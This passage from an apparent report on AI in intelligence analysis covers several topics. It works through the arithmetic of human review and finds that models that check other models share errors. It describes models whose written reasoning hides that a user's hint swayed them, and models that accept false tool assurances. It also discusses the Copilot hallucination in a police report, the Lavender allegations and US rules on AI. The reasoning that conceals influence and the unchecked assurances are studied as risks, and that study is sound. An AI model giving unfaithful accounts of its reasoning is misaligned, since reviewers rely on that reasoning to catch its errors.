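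AI can also give reviewers more text to check. Suppose a supervisor has six hours a day to review four drafts, or 90 minutes for each. If AI lets his analysts write eight, he has only 45 minutes for each. According to The Cipher Brief's article on the speed of intelligence work, rigorous analytic tradecraft is hard to speed up, and review is part of that tradecraft. Siddique describes how managers can make the problem worse by tightening the schedule after they see an AI finish a first version in minutes, then tightening it again because nothing in the output looks wrong. Cutting experienced staff would also reduce the time for each draft, because the remaining reviewers would each have more drafts to check.

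### When does human review help?

A tool plus a human reviewer can be less accurate than the tool alone, and some arithmetic shows why. All the figures here are illustrative, since no agency has published real ones.

Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *u* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, *o* the share of wrong outputs that he accepts, and *r* the chance that he corrects an error once he has rejected it. If we assume that a right output is lost when he rejects it, then:

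final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*r*

A hurried supervisor's review can make an AI tool's output less accurate. For example, a tool that is right 90% of the time would produce 900 true claims and 100 false ones out of 1,000. If the supervisor rejects 5% of the true claims, 45 are lost. If he accepts 80% of the false claims and corrects 60% of the 20 he rejects, he fixes 12. That leaves 855 + 12 = 867 correct claims, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86.7%.

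A more careful supervisor rejects 2% of the true claims (18) and 70% of the false ones (70). He has the same chance of correcting a false claim he rejects, so he corrects 42. That leaves 882 + 42 = 924 correct claims, or 92.4%, which is better than the tool alone.

Review helps when the errors it corrects outnumber the true claims it loses, which means that (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*r* must be greater than *au*. Rearranged, the condition is:

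*u* < (1 − *a*)/*a* × (1 − *o*)*r*

The fraction (1 − *a*)/*a* is the number of wrong outputs for every right one. It falls from 1/9 at 90% accuracy to 1/99 at 99%. As the tool improves, the reviewer has far fewer errors to correct and more true claims to reject by mistake. The table gives the largest share of true claims that each supervisor can reject before his review does more harm than good.

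| Tool's accuracy | Hurried supervisor (accepts 80% of errors) | Careful supervisor (accepts 30% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The careful supervisor rejects 2% of true claims, so he would slightly improve the results of a tool that is 95% accurate but reduce the accuracy of a 99% accurate tool to about 97.4%. In practice he would probably be less careful with the more accurate tool, because experiments on automation bias suggest that people check a reliable aid less. So *o* tends to rise along with *a*, and both increases make the condition harder to meet.

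This is a poor argument for dropping review, because the formula omits several things that matter in an agency. It treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the hurried supervisor strikes out every claim he rejects, removing 45 true claims and 20 false ones. That is worthwhile if a false claim that reaches the president does more than 2.25 times as much damage as a missing true one, as it surely does when the claim is something like "two independent sources report the order to test".

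When a supervisor rejects a true claim, he usually writes "are you sure?" in the margin, and the analyst opens the report and puts the claim back in. Assuming that every rejected true claim is lost for good is therefore also too harsh. If 80% of the true claims he rejects are restored this way, he loses 9 instead of 45, and even his hurried review raises accuracy slightly, to 90.3%. The rechecking takes the analyst an afternoon.

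The formula also covers only what the tool wrote. A missing hypothesis is not one of the 1,000 claims, yet a reviewer who raises the possibility of a rehearsal may do more good than one who corrects a dozen dates. It leaves out the effect of review on the analyst, too, who works more carefully when she expects questions. Including these factors would mostly strengthen the case for human review. They suggest that an agency should focus review on the few claims that would do real damage if false, and on what is missing from the text.

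### Models that check other models

If people have too little time to check a model's draft, an agency could have a second model check it. How useful this is depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, all from 2025 or earlier. On the main set of 1,000 items, each model classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. An automated citation checker does much the same task when it compares a claim with the report cited for it.

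The standard measure of overlap is the effective number of voters, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*), where *n* is the number of models and *c* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *c* is 0 and nine models count as nine voters. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for nine independent voters of the same quality. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, so a model that disagreed with the majority was not always plainly wrong. But a supervisor who sees all nine models agree would not expect the answer to be wrong one time in eleven.

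Newer models are more accurate but no more independent of one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from three companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Suppose one model checks another's claims, and each gets 8 in 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same claim less than once in 100. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong about five times in 100, so the second model catches only about three of the first one's eight errors.

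Using a checker from a different company did not help much, since errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Mixing strong models with much weaker ones made errors more independent but did not reliably increase accuracy. On the same test, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Hossain and colleagues do not know why the strong models fail together.

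*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. It also found that when one model grades another, the grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same wrong answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself. An agency that estimated its chatbot's error rate this way would get a number that was too low. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even using a different type of checker may not solve the problem, because language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. Some of those errors may only reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the answers.

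A model used for checking also has to handle output from other programs. Liu and Gao (2026) studied this with computer code in *Trusting the Tool*. They gave models C or C++ functions, with notes supposedly from an analysis program, and asked whether each function had a security flaw. Some notes falsely listed the missing safety check as present in a flawed function, or a safety check as missing from a repaired one. The model could have detected either error by reading the code. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes on the same operations, across eleven model configurations.

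False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes they raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked the same model to verify each note separately, it refuted the two kinds about equally often (79% and 76%), which shows that it could recognise most false assurances but seldom checked them without being asked. The effect varied, and two models that flagged nearly everything as flawed at first seemed unaffected. The experiment used few of the strongest current models and ran most models without extended reasoning.

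In an intelligence agency, "this report has two independent sources" is an assurance. If a search tool attaches that note to the ministry official's report and a second model reviews the draft, Liu and Gao's results suggest that the second model may well repeat the note as fact. It would be more likely to check a warning that the report has only one source. The danger is therefore greatest with notes that make a draft look safe, which are also the notes a busy supervisor most wants to see.

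### Does a model's displayed reasoning help a reviewer?

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to the answer. A supervisor could read these steps like an analyst's notes. They would help him find errors only if they reflected how the model produced the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges this. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the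 model. For hints that gave the user's opinion, the average was 53.9%.

The most worrying hint for intelligence analysis is the user's opinion. Our analyst writes, "I think A is about to test. Please review my draft." The model agrees and lists the fuel trucks, the cancelled leave and the ministry official as its reasons. Based on Young's figures, there is a fair chance that the analyst's opinion decided the model's answer and that the reasoning does not mention it. Her supervisor then sees what looks like a second opinion. The exact rates need some caution, because Young reports that classifying the same responses in different ways changed the overall figure by nearly 13 percentage points.

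The reviewer may not see the model's reasoning, because many products hide it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the visible answers. A word count cannot distinguish an admission that the hint influenced the answer from a passing mention, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, an agency that wants its supervisors to know what influenced an answer would do better to keep the reasoning.

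Keeping a record of a model's reasoning doesn't settle which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model from each point in its reasoning 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. If the share jumps after a step, that step mattered. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences saying it might have made an error, and both look equally important to a reader. The first had no effect, but the second, about the position of a single point, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

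Du and colleagues then asked other models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A specially trained model did fairly well when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer but poorly when it ended in a right one. The experiment used small models and mathematics problems, so it does not show how large models reason about foreign leaders. Intelligence questions could be harder to judge, because nobody can rerun real events 50 times to compare the outcomes.

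Displayed reasoning is still worth reading. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that it can be very useful for monitoring a model even when it is incomplete. Du and colleagues mention research in which displayed reasoning tended to be more accurate when the model needed it to solve the problem. A supervisor can use it to find faults, such as a misread date or a failure to consider a rehearsal, but well-written reasoning is not a good reason to approve a draft.

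### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may become less able to catch errors over several years, although the earlier calculation assumed their ability was fixed. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with leaving people only the tasks that designers cannot automate. Operators lose their skills because they no longer practise the ordinary work, and monitoring the machine is exhausting. They must still step in and do something difficult on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated systems need more training than before, although many managers expect to save on it.

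An analyst who lets a chatbot summarise every batch of reports for three years is in a similar position. When the summary is wrong, she has to notice it and redo the work herself, with less practice at reading forty reports and keeping them all in mind. In the formula, *o* goes up and *r* goes down. If the careful supervisor's *o* rose from 30% to 50% and his *r* fell from 60% to 40%, final accuracy would drop from 92.4% to 90.2%, barely better than the tool alone.

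The most striking evidence of skill loss among professionals comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after doctors had become used to having it. Within months, the share of these examinations in which the doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

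The researchers did not assign the AI to some doctors and withhold it from others, so something else, such as the patients or the workload, may have changed between the two periods. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a quick visual skill, closer to finding a launcher in a photograph than to judging a leader's intentions. The study is therefore a good reason to test imagery analysts without their software now and then, but weaker evidence about analysts who write assessments.

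Studies of learning are closer to written analysis. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group while practising, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and did not finish significantly faster. Liu and Gao mention a related result from office-type work, where people given fluent assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least, which suggests that an analyst could sincerely tell her supervisor she had mastered a file when she had not.

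Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but a survey based on self-reports cannot show that AI caused the difference. Respondents also said their effort had moved from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work, which may be as much a sensible change in how they work as a loss.

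Whether AI weakens a skill depends heavily on who does the thinking during the task. Bastani and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, and it largely removed the harm. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students in a Harvard physics course learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Agency tools, however, are built to produce text, and an analyst late in the workday wants a finished paragraph rather than hints or explanations.

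### Junior analysts and the time AI frees

New analysts traditionally learn by doing dull, basic work such as summarising reports. Senior colleagues correct the summaries, and the analysts learn which sources have been wrong before and which signs mean little at a given time of year. After a few hundred rounds of this, they can correct other people's work. The CIA's planned AI co-workers are meant to help with these same basic tasks. Pfaff, in the CIA journal, worries that AI co-authorship will reduce the back-and-forth with mentors through which junior analysts develop judgment. She has no data on this either, and nobody seems to have published any on analysts.

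If reliance on AI keeps new analysts from learning to catch errors, the harm would take a long time to appear. Today's supervisors learned to read reports before chatbots existed, so they can often tell when a summary sounds wrong. The people who will hold those jobs in 2040 are starting now. An agency could get good results from AI for ten years while experienced reviewers check the work, then discover that it has trained too few replacements. However, a beginner can ask a chatbot the basic questions she would be embarrassed to ask a senior colleague, and she may learn about a country's missile forces faster than her predecessors did.

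Advocates reply that analysts should not spend their careers on work that a machine can do. If a tool saves our analyst five hours a week on summaries, she can use that time to question the collectors about the ministry official, work out what a rehearsal would look like from above, or argue with the colleague at the NSA. These tasks are harder than summarising and probably build more judgment. Analysts have also given up many skills without regret. Few can now find a paper file in a basement archive, and their assessments are no worse for it.

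The reply is persuasive for skills that an analyst doesn't need in order to check the tool. For example, she can still see whether a citation is right after she has forgotten how to format one. But if her job is to catch bad summaries of conflicting reports, she still needs to be able to read those reports herself. The reply also depends on her getting the five hours. If her manager fills them with more drafts, she has less practice at the old work and no time for the harder work that was supposed to replace it.

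## Has over-reliance already caused intelligence failures?

The best-documented case of an AI error in an intelligence report comes from an English police force. Inspectors there could interview the people involved and read their letters, which outsiders can seldom do at a national agency. Much less is documented outside policing. The most serious allegation concerns the choice of bombing targets in Gaza, and the Israeli military disputes it.

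### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in a European competition. Maccabi's supporters could not attend because the city's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the police, had decided on 16 October to allow them no tickets. The group acted on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. After a public outcry, it agreed to reconsider the decision on 24 October and asked the police to set out their intelligence in writing.

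In that report, the police wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against the London club West Ham United. There was no such match. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The force would have discovered the mistake by asking London's police how Maccabi supporters had behaved at the supposed match, which Mann said a proper intelligence report would have involved.

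The force took another six weeks to admit where the match had come from, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee. On 1 December, Chief Constable Craig Guildford blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January, he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. On 12 January, he wrote to say that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because his staff had not told him, but found that others in the force already knew by 6 January. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

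Meanwhile, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, was conducting its own interviews. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then its chief inspector, reported that one interviewee had attributed the match to Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the police report. The other seven concerned Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, which had led to serious disorder.

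| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave inspectors a figure of 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, with no significant disorder outside the city centre |
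| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report refers to an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

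Cooke traced only the first of these to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee concluded from confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but it did not say which. The figure of 5,000 looks like a human mistake, because the Dutch commanders said they had mentioned that number in connection with a match in Paris, and Guildford later called it a "professional assumption". The claim about the river is more troubling, because the force had already reviewed the official Dutch reports, which describe almost the reverse. If Copilot supplied that claim, somebody chose its answer over better evidence the force already had.

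### Did Copilot cause the ban?

The imaginary match can't have caused the original decision, because it first appeared in the report for the 24 October meeting, eight days after that decision. The police had changed their minds about admitting the supporters after a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October and a review of the Dutch reports. They also had grounds for concern because in September they had received intelligence, which they rated as high-confidence, that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Cooke watched recordings of the two oral briefings that the group heard before its decision and, apart from a discrepancy about burnt flags, did not find them materially inaccurate.

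The claims about Amsterdam make the AI's role harder to rule out. On 10 October, the gold commander, the officer in charge of the force's strategy for the match, sent the group's chair a letter containing several of the false statements. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's contents came from an AI search, so the search took place at least six days before the ban. Cooke points out that these inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. Copilot may therefore have strengthened a view they were already forming. Nobody has published the query or the answer, so the size of any effect is hard to judge.

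Cooke's main explanation was confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief, and the committee agreed. The force did not consult police outside the Netherlands about Maccabi's more recent European matches, or Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban. The police seem to have accepted false claims because the claims fitted what they already believed, so an officer who trusted AI no more than other sources could have made the same mistake. In automation bias, as usually described, people doubt their own observations because a machine disagrees with them.

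Several people had a chance to stop the false match:

- The silver commander, who was responsible for the tactical plan, prepared the report, and somebody at the most senior level of the force approved it.
- Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the officer who ran intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report.
- The advisory group, in the committee's view, failed to challenge the police enough, although the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.
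- The elected police and crime commissioner told MPs he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted it.

The officer who spoke to the Dutch commanders had also thrown away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so nobody could establish exactly what they had told him.

The force clearly over-relied on AI. This made a bad report worse and helped destroy confidence in the force, but it was probably not the main reason for the ban. The case also provides little evidence about whether trained intelligence staff would have caught the error, because the force bypassed the people whose job was to validate the material.

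Even so, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told Parliament on the day Cooke's findings came out that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, according to AP's *UK government urges police official to quit over ban of Maccabi* (2026). The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports that he retired that week and blamed a "political and media frenzy". Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work.

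In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the police in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Guildford and a senior officer allegedly did not ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The IOPC has made no findings against any of them. It said in its announcement that the 24 October report had "underpinned" the ban, but according to Cooke's chronology, the group had already agreed the ban, so the report can only have helped to keep it in place.

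### Other police cases

The West Midlands case is not the only one under investigation. In October 2026, the IOPC said it was running two independent investigations into allegations of gross misconduct involving AI. It also knew of other cases that forces had handled without referring them. Its director general, Rachel Watson, warned that officers could commit misconduct by accident if they did not know what their force allowed.

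A senior detective in Derbyshire is under investigation for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). Even if investigators confirm the allegation, this would be a failure of criminal investigation, not of intelligence analysis.

A problem with facial recognition is closer to over-reliance in the strict sense. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* summarises a national inspection, which found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. The software suggests that a face in a video resembles one in the police's files, and an officer who treats this as an identification may arrest the wrong person. The summary gives no count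 of such arrests.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The allegation about Gaza also concerns software that picks out individuals, but with far deadlier consequences. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He based it on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023.

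According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use. Some of the mistakes involved people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

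One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. This check catches women the system selected by mistake but misses every man it wrongly selected. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. One person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need around 18 years of full-time work at an hour each, so a commander in a hurry might prefer the shorter check.

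The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides agree that software compiled information on suspected militants and that people were involved between the software's output and the bombing. They disagree about what those people did. The six officers are a serious source because they had direct experience and gave detailed accounts, but outsiders cannot question them or see the records. The Guardian's simultaneous report was not independent confirmation, because Abraham had shared the testimony with the newspaper. The military mostly described what its rules required, but tired officers can ignore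 even a clear rule. No independent inquiry seems to have examined the system's records.

If the officers' account is accurate, over-reliance by individuals explains only part of the harm. They said commanders knew the error rate and chose to proceed. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target was doing what his superiors expected, so better training in automation bias would not have helped him much. The officers also said that the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant. People set that limit, and strikes within it would have killed many civilians even if Lavender had made no mistakes.

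### Choosing a target and writing an assessment

Lavender, often cited as a warning about AI in intelligence, nominates targets, which is a different job from writing an assessment. Such a system sorts thousands of people by whether they belong on a list, whereas an analyst writing an assessment has to argue for an answer to one question, often a vague one.

This makes errors in target lists easier to count, in principle. An agency can check several hundred names and estimate an error rate for the rest, as the Israeli officers say their colleagues did. It has no comparable sample to check for a question like what A's leader wants from the summit.

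A wrong name on a target list can get someone killed within hours, whereas an assessment normally goes through several reviews before an official acts on it, and the official can ask for more evidence. But one bad assessment can mislead a whole government, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq did.

As the officers describe it, Lavender was also a scoring system rather than a chatbot, so it could not have misled them with fluent prose or convincing citations. But human checks on written analysis could likewise become a formality when there are too many outputs and too little time.

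### Has it happened at a national agency?

No published inquiry, inspector general's report or press investigation seems to tie a specific error in a national agency's written assessment to an AI tool. The CIA retracted or revised 19 products in February 2026, but none of their flaws are known to have come from AI, and analysts had no chatbots for most of the decade under review.

In the main findings of its inquiry, released in February 2025, the Israeli military attributed its failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 more to a long-held belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war than to technology. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack but judged it unrealistic. Critics sometimes blame technology because the military trusted sensors and cameras along the Gaza border. But analysts also held on to theories for too long before computers existed,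 and there is no public evidence that an AI tool led to this mistake.

### Why failures and successes are hard to count

An AI error is counted only if it gets past the reviewers and somebody then notices it, traces it to the AI and tells the public. All of this happened in the West Midlands case, but it nearly did not. Anyone could use old football results to check the claim about the match. Somebody leaked the report to the press. MPs could question the chief constable in public, and inspectors obtained about 200 documents and conducted 20 interviews. Even so, the chief constable twice gave a wrong explanation, and if no one inside the force had spoken up, the public might still believe that the match came from a Google search.

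Suppose instead that the missile analyst's chatbot invents a test that A supposedly ran before an earlier summit, and the claim reaches the White House. The few people with access to the records might notice. If they did, the agency could quietly correct the assessment, and any questions from Congress would probably come behind closed doors. If A then launches a missile for unrelated reasons, the assessment will look like a success. Unless someone recorded which sentences the chatbot wrote, the agency may blame the analyst for the mistake.

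Secrecy hides successes too. If a search tool finds an intercepted call that reveals a rehearsal, the agency cannot easily announce it without alerting the target to the surveillance. A supervisor who deletes a hallucination from a draft has prevented a failure, but nobody outside the agency will hear about it.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that AI tools have caused no serious errors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they have caused ten at national agencies, and that each had a 5% chance of becoming public by now. The chance that none would have become public is about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). If there had been no errors, the chance would be 100%. Someone who initially thought ten errors and no errors equally likely should now put the chance of no errors at about 63%. If each error had only a 1% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about 53%. The lack of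 public cases would be strong evidence that the tools had done no serious harm only if exposure were fairly likely, say 50% for each error.

The lack of publicly known failures therefore doesn't prove that the tools are safe. It isn't a sign of hidden failures either, because it is slightly more likely if there have been none. The lack of detailed public successes is also weak evidence, though perhaps a little stronger, that the tools have not helped much, since agencies that want money and support for AI have a reason to publicise what they can. The CIA announced that AI had generated an intelligence report, but it has not published the report or any measure of its accuracy.

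## What rules govern analysts' use of AI today?

MPs examining the West Midlands case could ask whether the police had authorised the use of Copilot. It is harder to find out what a US intelligence analyst may do with a chatbot. No public law or directive seems to forbid analysts from using a language model to search, summarise or draft, and none specifies how much of the output they must check. The official texts mostly make analysts answerable for the result and require agencies to test and keep track of their tools. In June 2026, the White House withdrew part of these rules and ordered officials to write new ones.

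### What the analytic standards imply

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 binds every agency in the intelligence community but does not mention AI. The director of national intelligence approved it again in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *IC Analytic Standards*. Two of the duties it imposes nevertheless apply to AI.

ODNI requires analysts to be objective, which includes using techniques that expose and reduce bias and being alert to the influence of existing analytic positions. ODNI presumably meant earlier assessments, but a chatbot's first answer can influence an analyst in the same way. If our missile analyst considers only the launch that the chatbot suggested, and never the possibility of a rehearsal, she has arguably breached this duty.

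ICD 203 also requires an analyst to describe the methodologies behind a judgment. Whether that includes an AI tool depends on how she used it. If her judgment depends on software that counted vehicles in 200 satellite pictures, the software is plainly part of her methodology, and she should describe it and its weaknesses. If a search tool merely found a report that she then read, her judgment rests on the report, and she can probably leave the tool out. If a chatbot summarised 40 reports and she opened only six, her judgment rests partly on its summaries of the other 34, and ICD 203 does not settle whether she has to mention the chatbot.

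The wording also gives her some discretion, because analysts "must" be objective but products "should" identify methodologies. ODNI lets agencies adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline, and add their own. The CIA may well have told its analysts when to mention a chatbot, but it does not seem to have published such a rule. ODNI has issued a separate standard for public and commercially bought information that covers AI-assisted services and generative AI, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. That standard would matter more to an analyst using the CIA's Osiris than to one using a chatbot on secret reports.

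### ICD 505, the directive on AI

The community does have a directive on AI. Avril Haines, President Biden's director of national intelligence, signed ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI later made a technical amendment to reflect President Trump's orders against diversity programmes, so his officials had evidently looked at the directive and kept it, at least for a time. It binds all the agencies, and some of its provisions apply directly to analysts:

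- They remain responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI.
- They must understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with, and keep to it.
- They must be able to challenge an AI finding, and to reject or replace it when appropriate.
- Recipients must learn, for example through a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive.

Under the first of these rules, our analyst cannot excuse a false sentence by saying the chatbot wrote it. The rule also covers her supervisor and the official who approved the chatbot, but ODNI does not say how they should share responsibility.

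Despite ODNI's rule on notice, a reader who sees no label can't conclude that no AI was involved. ODNI does not define "substantially", so if an analyst has a model draft the paragraph on alternative explanations and then rewrites half of it, one agency might label the page and another might not. ODNI also refers to recipients of "data", which may or may not include the White House official who reads a finished assessment. Agencies can also leave the notice out if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods require it.

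ODNI also exempts most use of free public AI tools from everything in the directive except risk management. The exemption applies as long as no agency has modified the tool, staff use it on the same terms as the public, and the use complies with other laws and policies. If an agency lets our analyst put unclassified questions to a free chatbot, the notice rule does not cover the answers, although ICD 203 still covers the assessment. If the agency forbids this and she does it anyway, the whole directive applies. Typing classified material into the chatbot would have far more serious consequences for her under secrecy laws.

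Most of the directive's other requirements apply to agencies, which must decide whether each tool suits each use, test it for unexpected changes in performance, audit it periodically and enter its model in a central registry. They must also tell users how to report bad outputs and set up procedures for reporting misuse, anonymously where appropriate. Where relevant, they must design and deploy AI so that analysts can meet ICD 203 and its companion, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. A chatbot that summarised forty reports without citing any of them would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

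### The 2020 principles

The intelligence community's AI ethics principles and the longer framework that accompanies them, both from 2020, are advisory. The ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* describes both documents as "intended to guide personnel" on whether and how to use AI. However, ICD 505 requires agencies, at a minimum, to follow them when protecting privacy and civil liberties.

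The *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* commits U.S. intelligence agencies to tempering technological guidance with human judgment, especially when an action could take away someone's constitutional rights. That emphasis is more useful for deciding whether to put an American under surveillance than for judging whether a summary of reports about a foreign launch site is good enough to use.

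### The rule on AI-only analysis that disappeared

The most direct public rule on AI-written analysis, which has probably lapsed, barred agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they warned readers of this clearly enough. The rule was part of a framework that accompanied NSM-25, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum President Biden issued in October 2024. The think tank CSIS, in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, called the memorandum by far the most comprehensive statement yet of US national security policy on AI.

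This rule was still in force when the CIA announced in April 2026 that it had generated a report with AI. If Semafor was right that no human was involved, and if the report counted as analysis, the CIA would have had to warn its readers. The rule would not have covered a report an analyst had lightly edited, because it would no longer be based solely on AI.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded "associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the companion framework, which was issued on the same day as NSM-25 and for the same purpose. The White House called NSM-25 outdated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The U.S. Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics*, an official list of AI documents, still included the framework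 in July, but the page had not been updated, and a listing there does not keep a rescinded document in force.

The rescission's effect on ICD 505 is less clear. The better reading is that the directive survives, because ODNI issued it under statutes and an older executive order and did not cite NSM-25 as its legal authority. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it at the end of July 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list was on an archive site. ICD 505 could also be read as "associated guidance" that was rescinded with the Biden texts. ODNI had based the directive's risk management on those texts, requiring agencies to adopt, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices in NSM-25 and its framework, and to carry out impact assessments consistent with both. If the directive survives, our analyst is still responsible for what she writes with AI, but an agency checking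 which minimum practices apply will find references to documents that the president has withdrawn.

### What replaces it

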